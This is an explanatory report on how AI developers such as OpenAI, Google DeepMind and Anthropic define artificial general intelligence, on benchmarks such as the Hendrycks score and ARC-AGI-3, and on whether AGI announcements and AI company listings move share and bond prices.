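# How AI Developers Define Artificial General Intelligence, and Whether Announcements of It Move Financial Markets

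## What is AGI, and what does it mean for a market to react to it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad abilities at about the human level or above. Several companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, say they aim to build it, and investors have put very large sums behind them. There is no agreed threshold for AGI, so people disagree about whether a given system has reached it. A machine able to do most human work would change profits, wages and interest rates, so a believable report that one exists could move share and bond prices.

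### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, feared that countries able to automate weapons production would feel pressure to build up first and strike first, and he thought advanced AI was one way they could automate it. By AGI he meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and are "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks ranging from managing a mine to planning a battle.

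The term did not spread from Gubrud's paper. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) credits Shane Legg with coining it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud's paper. (Legg later co-founded DeepMind and is one of the 2026 paper's authors.) In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel puts the episode at "2002 or so". He recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities and had provisionally called it "Real AI", a title he thought too controversial. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel took it without much enthusiasm because the other suggestions were worse. He dates the book to 2005, but Burnell and colleagues cite it as 2007.

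The futurist Ray Kurzweil was using an existing term, "strong AI", for much the same idea, but Goertzel had two objections to it. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed an insult to the builders of a program like Deep Blue, which played chess very well. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel wanted a contrast with narrow AI, which is software that is intelligent only within one domain, such as playing chess or driving a car. Another advantage of "general" was that it recalled the g factor, psychologists' name for the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

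The term began as a claim about breadth. According to *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026), its meaning has since drifted, and many people now use it for intelligence beyond the human level. Breadth and level are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models, programs that learn by predicting the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything. Because of this breadth, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that AGI arrived with language models some years ago. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, disagrees, arguing that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first. The two men differ over what should count as AGI, and neither's case depends on a disputed fact about what the models can do.

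### Three families of definition

Under an **economic definition**, AGI is a system that can do most of the work employers pay people to do, or that can earn some stated amount of money. This definition judges a system by its results rather than by how it thinks, much as a restaurant owner judges a cook by the dishes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition of this type in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, and note that it is close to the one in OpenAI's charter.

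Under a **cognitive definition**, AGI is a system that matches the range of human mental abilities, such as memory, attention, reasoning and social understanding. Strength in one ability cannot make up for failure in another. Burnell and colleagues use this approach, with ten faculties and a comparison group of adults who have finished secondary school.

A **learning definition** is based on how efficiently a system picks up skills that its makers did not train into it. When two people try a card game that is new to both, the better learner is the one who plays well after three rounds, no matter how many other games each of them knows. Bach's complaint about reading the whole internet reflects this kind of definition.

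The early texts show traces of the split. Gubrud wrote about replacing people in industrial and military operations, which is close to an economic definition. The Goertzel and Pennachin book, as Burnell and colleagues quote it, required that systems be able to learn to solve problems they "didn't know about at the time of their creation".

A system can meet one definition of AGI and fail others. Suppose a company trains a system called Ledger on decades of office records, and it keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers as well as a competent employee. If jobs like these make up more than half of the paid work in the economy, Ledger meets an economic definition. But suppose someone invents a card game and teaches it to Ledger and to a teenager. The teenager plays passably after three rounds, while Ledger needs ten thousand recorded games. Ledger falls far short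 of a learning definition. It probably fails a cognitive one too, since learning is one of the abilities on that definition's list and Ledger would score below the typical adult.

A defender of the economic view could reasonably reply that jobs change, so a system that can't learn would soon be unable to do them. But Ledger's makers could retrain it every month on new records, and its customers might never notice that it can't learn by itself. Price also matters. If Ledger cost $5,000 an hour to run, it could still do most paid work, but hardly anyone would pay for it. It would meet an economic definition based on what a system can do, but not one based on what it earns.

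Forecasts depend heavily on the definition used. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines, it was 2116. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so the dates may be outdated, but the 69-year gap between them came from a difference in wording and target. Sarma and colleagues also report that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same data and definition.

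### Releases and declarations

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models of its time. A model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, and a model release is the day a lab makes a new one public.

Labs usually publish benchmark results alongside a release. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models with each other or with people. Its scores can be misleading. According to Sarma and colleagues, leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, meaning that the best models all score too high for the test to distinguish between them. The test questions may also have appeared in a model's training data. And a score depends partly on the harness, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and retains and what actions it can take during the test.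 Burnell and colleagues compare attributing a gain from the harness to the model itself to deciding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator.

A declaration is a public statement by a lab or an executive that AGI has been reached. A model release gives investors something they can check, because it has a definite date and customers can try the model, see what it costs and compare it with a rival's. A declaration adds the speaker's judgement, under a definition the speaker has often chosen and sometimes not stated. It can be hedged, and it can come without a new product. Musser describes OpenAI as saying that AGI "may have arrived or become imminent" with the release of its model Astra on September 3, 2026.

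That case also shows why the effects of releases and declarations are hard to separate. If a lab releases a model and its executives talk about AGI in the same few days, share prices could rise because of the product, the talk, or unrelated news. Evidence of how markets react to releases is therefore not enough to show how they react to declarations.

### Shares, bonds and yields

A share is a small stake in a company. Its price depends on the profits that buyers expect the company to make over many years, so news about the distant future can move it today. A bond is a loan that investors can buy and sell. The borrower, often a government, promises fixed payments on fixed dates, and the bond's yield is the annual return it offers at its current price.

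Bond prices and yields move in opposite directions. Suppose a government bond promises a single payment of $1,050 a year from now. A buyer who pays $1,000 for it earns $50, a yield of 5%. If other investors then bid the price up to $1,001, the next buyer earns only $49, a yield of about 4.9%. The yield has fallen by about ten basis points, the unit traders use for hundredths of a percentage point. The price rose by only 0.1% because the bond had just a year to run. For a bond making its single payment in ten years, the same fall in yield would mean a price rise of nearly 1%.

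Inflation reduces the value of these returns. If consumer prices rise by 2% over the year, the buyer who earned 4.9% can afford only about 2.9% more than before. That increase of about 2.9% is the real interest rate. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields give a real rate without anyone having to guess future inflation.

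News moves a price only to the extent that it changes investors' expectations. Suppose a company's shares would be worth $200 if it built AGI and $100 if it did not. If investors put the chance at one half, the shares should trade at around $150, and a convincing announcement of success would lift them by $50. If investors were already 95% sure, the shares would trade at about $195 and the same announcement would add only $5. Traders would say the news was almost entirely "priced in".

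If a company declares that it has achieved AGI and its share price stays flat, the reason is ambiguous. Investors may have expected the news, they may not believe it, or they may believe it but doubt that the company will keep the profits.

### Reading private companies through listed ones

A more basic difficulty, until November 2026, was that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had shares on a stock exchange. A private company gets a new valuation when it raises money or lets investors trade existing stakes, which may happen only a few times a year. Barchart's *SoftBank Stock Spikes as OpenAI Prepares for Historic IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's valuation at $150 billion in September 2024 and $730 billion in February 2026. There were no daily exchange prices between those dates to match to particular announcements.

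Investors and researchers have had to look instead at listed companies with a stake in the labs. The clearest example is the Japanese investment group SoftBank, which was due to own roughly 13% of OpenAI by October 2026. In June its shares fell 13% in a day on reports that OpenAI might delay its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of shares to the public, according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026). Other moves are harder to attribute to OpenAI. SoftBank gained close to 25% over five trading sessions in May as OpenAI prepared to file for a listing, but the chip designer Arm, which SoftBank controls, rose by 15% and then by more than 16% on consecutive days during that period. Barchart also notes that holding companies often trade for less than their assets are worth, so even when only OpenAI's value changes, SoftBank's share price may not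 fully reflect it.

The signal is even weaker for larger owners. Amazon and Google each held Anthropic stakes worth more than $100 billion at its offer price, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If a company worth $2 trillion owns a $100 billion stake and news raises the stake's value by 10%, the gain is $10 billion, or 0.5% of the company's own value. Large technology shares often move by more than that on days with no AI news. Google DeepMind poses a similar problem because its parent company earns most of its money from advertising.

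Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, under the ticker ANT. They opened at $111.50, 34% above the $83 offer price, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at $97.17. The Nasdaq and S&P 500 indexes of US shares both fell more than 2% that day, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reported that by December 1 the company's market value was about $1.4 trillion, below the $1.5 trillion implied by the offer price.

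OpenAI is still private. It filed for a listing in June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not rush (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). It has since delayed the listing to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The AGI claims of September 2026 came before either company had a market price of its own. Anthropic's shares will make future announcements easier to study, but a couple of weeks of volatile trading is too short a period to establish how much they normally move in a day.

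## How do OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other developers define AGI?

Large AI developers have published several definitions of AGI, and the same system could count as AGI on Google DeepMind's scale but not under OpenAI's Charter. A company's announcement that it has reached AGI is therefore only as informative as its definition. Anthropic's chief executive prefers not to use the term.

### OpenAI

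OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI comes from its 2018 Charter, its statement of principles: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition is economic, and almost every word in it can be read strictly or loosely.

Whether a system outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how we measure work. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 do office jobs for $100,000. A program that outperforms people at every office job but no manual job covers 40% of the jobs and 69% of the pay, so it is AGI if we count wages but not if we count workers. We could also count tasks, since few jobs consist of a single activity. By that measure, a system could qualify by doing 80% of the tasks in every occupation, even if it couldn't do any entire job.

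"Economically valuable" doesn't specify when the work must be valuable. If software translates documents for almost nothing, employers soon spend very little on translation, and translators move to work that the software does badly. A system might therefore outperform people at most of the work employers paid for in 2018, but never at most of the work they are paying for at the time.

The definition also leaves open which humans the system must outperform. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions of AGI and matched OpenAI's to a system at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor. The wording does not require so high a bar, because a system that beat the average bookkeeper, the average lawyer and so on would also outperform humans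 in an ordinary sense.

"Highly autonomous" is just as vague, because OpenAI doesn't say how long a system must work alone or how much checking its work may need afterwards.

The Charter does not mention physical work. In the economy of 100 workers, leaving out manual jobs would raise the program's share of jobs from 40% to 100%. Morris and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. That inference is weaker now, since Forbes reported in May 2024 that OpenAI was rebuilding a robotics team.

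Morris and colleagues also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, may have no clear market value. Their second objection is that a definition based on economic value seems to require that someone put the system to work, which law or public opinion might prevent however capable the system was. This second objection has less force against the Charter's wording, because a laboratory can test whether a system outperforms people without selling it.

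The definition matters partly because OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if that rival comes close to building AGI first. The Charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger, but doesn't specify how success would be judged or by whom.

OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI*, a page online by 2024, defines AGI differently, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't mention work, pay or autonomy, and "generally" could mean "in every field" or "in most cases". A system that answered any question better than a professor but did nothing without a prompt would meet this definition but not the Charter's, which requires autonomy.

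In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale of five levels for tracking progress towards AGI. The levels are:

1. chatbots, which hold a conversation
2. reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate
3. agents, which take actions for a user
4. innovators, which help to make inventions
5. organisations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

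OpenAI put its own models on the first level and close to the second. The scale sorts systems by what they do and barely specifies how well they must do it. Systems also may not reach the levels in order, since one could help a chemist with an invention and still be unreliable at booking travel.

OpenAI's leaders have since played the term down. In August 2025 Sam Altman called it "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*. He and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, later set a different goal, a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and said they would define what that means when the time came. An automated researcher is a narrower target than AGI, and outsiders could more easily notice if it failed. But they can't hold OpenAI to a definition in advance if the company writes it only after building the system.

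By March 2025, OpenAI no longer expected AGI to arrive at a single moment. In a blog post that month, quoted by The Decoder, the company wrote that it used to expect a sudden jump from toy problems to world-changing systems, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". If that is right, the date of any declaration is somewhat arbitrary, and investors who have followed the series should learn little from the declaration. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft nevertheless made large sums depend on one.

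OpenAI revised its principles in April 2026. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the new text as focusing less on a future AGI and more on present questions of power. OpenAI still uses the term in *our principles*, where it says it expects to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. By September, its president, Greg Brockman, was applying the term to a model the company had just released.

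### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's researchers have published the most detailed schemes for defining AGI. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed replacing the single threshold with a scale, like the levels used to grade self-driving cars. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do that well).

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
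|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
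| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes | None |

Morris and colleagues first called level 4 "Virtuoso" and later renamed it. Above level 1, they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would compare its English prose only with that of people fluent in English. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, and it may do better or worse on the rest. In September 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but Morris and colleagues rated them level 1 overall because they were weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy.

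This scale includes "AGI" in the name of every general level from 1 to 4. ChatGPT was an "Emerging AGI" in 2023, so a company could have accurately called it that while meaning something very modest. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant. They treat Agüera y Arcas's view that language models are already AGI as a claim about level 1, and reply that breadth without reliable performance is not enough.

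The scale in "Levels of AGI" does not require physical skills, though it counts them as making a system more general. It does require metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking, which here includes learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system qualifies by what it can do, whether or not anyone uses it.

Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make higher levels of autonomy possible, but the people using them choose the level. A driving instructor, for example, might switch off a capable self-driving system so that a student can learn. A very capable system that its owners used only as a tool could therefore count as AGI for Morris and colleagues, whereas OpenAI's Charter makes autonomy part of the definition.

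The 2023 scheme does not include a test. Morris and colleagues did not list the tasks or set the share of them that a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, because people's abilities are also uneven. They did explain how to refute a claim that a system has reached a level, by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Outsiders could do this, but nobody could conclusively confirm such a claim.

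The cognitive framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 goes some way towards supplying the test. Eight of its ten faculties are basic ones:

- perception
- generation, which means producing outputs such as speech, text and movements
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses.

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic faculties at once. According to the paper, a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

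To test a system, evaluators first give it many tasks for each faculty, varied in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, so that the answers cannot have been in the system's training data, and an independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperformed on each faculty, which gives a profile of ten scores.

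At the second stage, access to tools can change what a test measures. For example, a test of memory for historical events measures searching if it allows internet searches. Burnell and colleagues have no general solution and want test designers to decide case by case whether to allow tools.

Drawing the human sample from all adults who finished secondary school changes what the percentiles mean. A system at the 50th percentile for programming was as good as a typical programmer in the 2023 scheme, but in the new one it would only need to beat people who mostly cannot program.

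The 2026 framework is stricter in another respect. One of the profiles that Burnell and colleagues describe is a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties, which would give it fewer weak spots than a typical person. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one adult in 1,024 would score above the median on every one. Human abilities tend to go together, but even if every pair had a correlation of 0.5, only about one adult in eleven would do so.

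Burnell and colleagues also describe a system that scores below the median on at least one faculty, and one that scores at the 99th percentile on all ten. They do not label any of these profiles AGI. A low score on one faculty shows that a system lacks human generality, but they set no threshold at which a company could announce that it had achieved AGI. They think even a system at the 99th percentile would need further scrutiny, because no sample of people captures the full range of human ability.

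It is also unclear how much physical ability the framework requires. Its detailed list of abilities under "generation" includes controlling a body or robotic parts, which the 2023 scheme treated as optional. Burnell and colleagues are more definite about learning. They think an AI system should be able to keep acquiring and retaining skills over time, whereas many current systems learn only during training or within a single conversation.

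Nobody could run the full procedure when the framework came out. Good tests were missing for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and many of the good tests that did exist were public. Burnell and colleagues announced that Google had opened a contest on Kaggle, a data-science competition website, for outsiders to build the missing tests.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that he finds "AGI" imprecise and weighed down by science fiction and hype. He writes about "powerful AI" instead, and lists its properties:

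- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write very good novels.
- It can use everything a person working remotely can use, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a capable employee would.
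- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- Its owner can run millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The copies can work separately or together.

Amodei's summary is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

This is a far higher bar than matching a typical adult. It also specifies that a system needs no body and must be able to work alone for weeks, two points that OpenAI's Charter leaves open. The last property on the list is unusual because it depends on hardware as much as on the model. A company with a brilliant model but only enough chips to run a hundred copies would not have powerful AI. The Nobel comparison is harder to apply. Laureates are outstanding in one field and often ordinary in others, so nobody could serve as the human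 benchmark for "most relevant fields", and Amodei proposes no test.

Anthropic's corporate documents use different terms. Morris and colleagues quote a 2023 mission statement about ensuring that "transformative AI helps people and society". They also describe Anthropic's safety policy from the same year, which grades models by the dangers they pose, on a scale based on the safety levels for biology laboratories. A model could move up that scale without becoming more general, for example by becoming useful to someone making a weapon.

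Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on October 26. The choice of defined terms in a prospectus matters because investors can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic uses the defined term "Company Purpose" for its mission of developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". The term appears 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), and the company warns that it cannot assure investors it will achieve the purpose. Since benefit to humanity has no threshold, Anthropic could not announce on a particular day that it had achieved it.

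Elsewhere in the filing, Anthropic's founders write that to build AI is "to harness cognition itself", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Saini and Wang report in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* that the company also expects AI to change the economy more than industrialisation or electricity did.

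A more concrete milestone is what Anthropic calls "closing the loop", or having AI improve its own successors. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers this the core of the business plan and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. OpenAI's goal of an autonomous researcher is similar. Both companies seem to be putting more weight on automating AI research than on general intelligence as such. Investors may find automation more useful to watch, because it would affect how fast every later model arrives.

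OpenAI's prospectus is not yet available for comparison. The company filed it confidentially, according to Saini and Wang, and US rules let a company keep a draft private until 15 days before it begins marketing its shares.

### Microsoft, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and Nvidia

In a February 2025 podcast, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed companies' self-declared AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking", The Decoder reports. He proposed instead judging AI by whether the world economy was growing at 10% a year. Growth figures are public, so this test is easy to check, but it would detect AGI only after businesses had adopted it widely, and a boom could have other causes.

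Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI business, had earlier suggested a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. He called a system that could do tasks like this "artificial capable intelligence", a stage short of AGI. Morris and colleagues like the test's emphasis on a long, realistic task, but object that it is narrow and that an AI pursuing only profit might do harm.

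Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, has used two definitions of AGI. In March 2024 he was willing to define it as software that did slightly better than most people on a set of tests, such as bar exams and medical entrance exams. Two years later the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining it as an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang accepted that definition, but noted that Fridman had not said the company must last. He suggested that an AI might create an app that a few billion people paid 50 cents for, and that the business could fold soon afterwards.

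Money tests like these give results that are hard to dispute, but a system can pass them by luck. If people set 100,000 AI agents to launching apps and one app becomes a craze, the agent behind it has passed Huang's test, though it may be no more capable than the 99,999 that failed. A fairer test would measure how often a system succeeds. It would also account for how much help the system had, because a founder with money, contacts and a well-known name could contribute a good deal to an "AI-run" company.

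Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in an April 2024 interview that AGI could mean an AI smarter than the smartest human. That is roughly the top level of Google DeepMind's scale, which Morris and colleagues call "artificial superintelligence" rather than AGI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told The Verge in January 2024 that he had no one-sentence definition of AGI and that breadth was the important part. By July 2025 he was describing Meta's aim as "personal superintelligence".

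In China, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in a September 2025 speech that AGI should free people from about 80% of their everyday work. He presented AGI as a stage toward superintelligence. His definition is economic, though he did not explain how to measure the 80%.

### Who decides, and who could check

Most of these definitions come from people whose companies would gain if investors believed the definitions had been met. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that we should consider this interest when assessing a definition, just as we would be wary of a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. A self-interested definition can still be a good one, but it needs outside checks. The paper proposes asking who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result,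 and who may change the wording later.

Aguilera Briones applies this approach to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Based on sources from 2024 and 2025, the claim would hold only under definitions based on task performance. Aguilera Briones reached no verdict under economic definitions, for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing workers. The paper's questions are more useful than its verdicts, because Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone and newer models might well change the results.

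The table below applies similar questions to the developers' definitions. "Not stated" means that the definition itself does not settle the point.

| Definition | Who decides | What is measured | Threshold | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Not stated | Paid work | Outperforms humans at "most" of it | Partly, after choosing a unit and a comparison group |
| OpenAI's five levels | OpenAI | Type of activity | Does the work of an organisation (top level) | Partly; the levels lack detailed tests |
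| Google DeepMind's levels, from Morris and colleagues | Not stated | Cognitive tasks | 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, for "Competent AGI" | Easier to refute than to confirm |
| Google DeepMind's framework, from Burnell and colleagues | Evaluators, with an independent audit | Ten mental faculties | None labelled AGI | Yes, once all the tests exist |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | Not stated | Intellect, independence, speed and number of copies | Smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | Partly; speed and task length are measurable |
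| Nadella's growth benchmark | Statistical agencies, in effect | World economic growth | 10% a year | Yes, but late, and the cause could be disputed |
| Suleyman's test | Whoever runs it | Profit | $100,000 turned into $1 million within months | Yes, with open accounts and repeated trials |
| Huang's test, as Fridman worded it | Buyers of the company's shares, in effect | Company value | More than $1 billion, even briefly | Yes for the value; harder for the AI's share of the credit |
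| Musk's definition | Not stated | Intelligence | Smarter than the smartest human | Not without an agreed test |
| Zuckerberg's description | Not stated | Breadth of ability | None | No |
| Wu's definition | Not stated | Everyday work | About 80% of it | Not without an agreed measure |

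## How do benchmark makers and forecasters test for AGI?

Few of the companies' definitions come with a test, so people outside the labs have written their own. One group scores AI systems on the abilities that IQ tests measure. Another measures how quickly the systems learn unfamiliar games, and a third has them do freelance work. The forecasting website Metaculus combined several tests in a question about when AGI will arrive. The AGI Society concluded in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

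### The Hendrycks score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They deliberately leave out physical skills and economic value.

"A Definition of AGI" takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They looked for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people who can repeat long strings of digits are also good at rearranging words in their heads, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability, in this case working memory. Almost all the major IQ tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory at least loosely.

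The framework has ten domains worth 10 points each, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI. Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, gives 2 points for deduction, 4 for finding a rule from examples, 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to an unstated rule. GPT-5 lost 2 points on finding rules and the point for adapting, so it scored 7 out of 10 in this domain.

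| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
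| Long-term memory storage | Summarise a story the user shared yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down what a speaker says | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

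A system can get a high total score while failing one domain completely. If one system scores 9 in each of the ten domains, and another scores 10 in nine domains and 0 in long-term memory storage, both total 90. But the second could pass an exam on Monday and have no memory of it on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues give the second case as an example, describing it as a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside the total.

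Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different average. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero brings the result down to zero. Both belong to a family of averages: raise each score to some power *p*, average the results, and undo the power. When *p* is 1 this is the ordinary average, as *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is a stricter average still. Fourati averages the results for all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. (Hendrycks and colleagues now give GPT-5's total as 57%.)

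The new figure also depends on choices about how to calculate it. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that they don't wipe out the whole score, and with that number GPT-5's geometric mean is 16%. A number a thousand times larger would still represent negligible ability, but it would roughly double that mean. Fourati also points out that 24% is close to the roughly 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on a reasoning benchmark, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by chance.

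GPT-5's score also depends on the equal weights. Removing long-term memory storage from the list would raise the score from 57% to 63%. Tripling its weight to 30% and shrinking the others proportionally would lower the score to 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings could be reasonable.

GPT-5's score is more than a year old, and in August 2026 the official website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expected a later model, GPT-5.4, to do better when run in a harness, especially on memory, but gave no number. In Khoja and Hiscott's essay *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, estimated a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott describe most of the missing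 abilities as ordinary engineering problems, but say long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. In a later note on the essay, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the forecast.

### ARC-AGI-3

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence in terms of learning. A system can score highly on a fixed task by memorising, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would cope with a task it has never seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, builds benchmarks based on this idea. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

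The foundation's first two benchmarks consisted of puzzles in which a system had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player gets no instructions and must experiment to work out the rules and the goal, then plan how to reach it. The games are turn-based, so fast reactions don't help.

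The designers tried to make prior knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go". Players need only basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and things that move with a purpose. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

The score compares the system's actions with those of people:

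1. Ten members of the public try each game, which none of them has seen before.
2. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how few actions they used, and takes roughly the middle one as the baseline. With five finishers, that is the third.
3. It divides the baseline by the system's number of actions and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for the level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.
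4. It averages the levels, giving later ones more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15.
5. It averages the scores for all the games.

Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first three levels of a five-level game, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. It gets 1 + 2 + 3 + 1 = 7 points out of 15, or 47%. A system can earn a little extra for beating the baseline on a level, but that can't make up for levels it doesn't finish.

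ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game. A model can reason for an hour before each move without losing points, though the foundation's leaderboard also shows how much each run cost. What the model learned in training doesn't count against it either. The test therefore measures how efficiently a system learns once the game has begun, and doesn't address Bach's complaint about needing to read the whole internet first.

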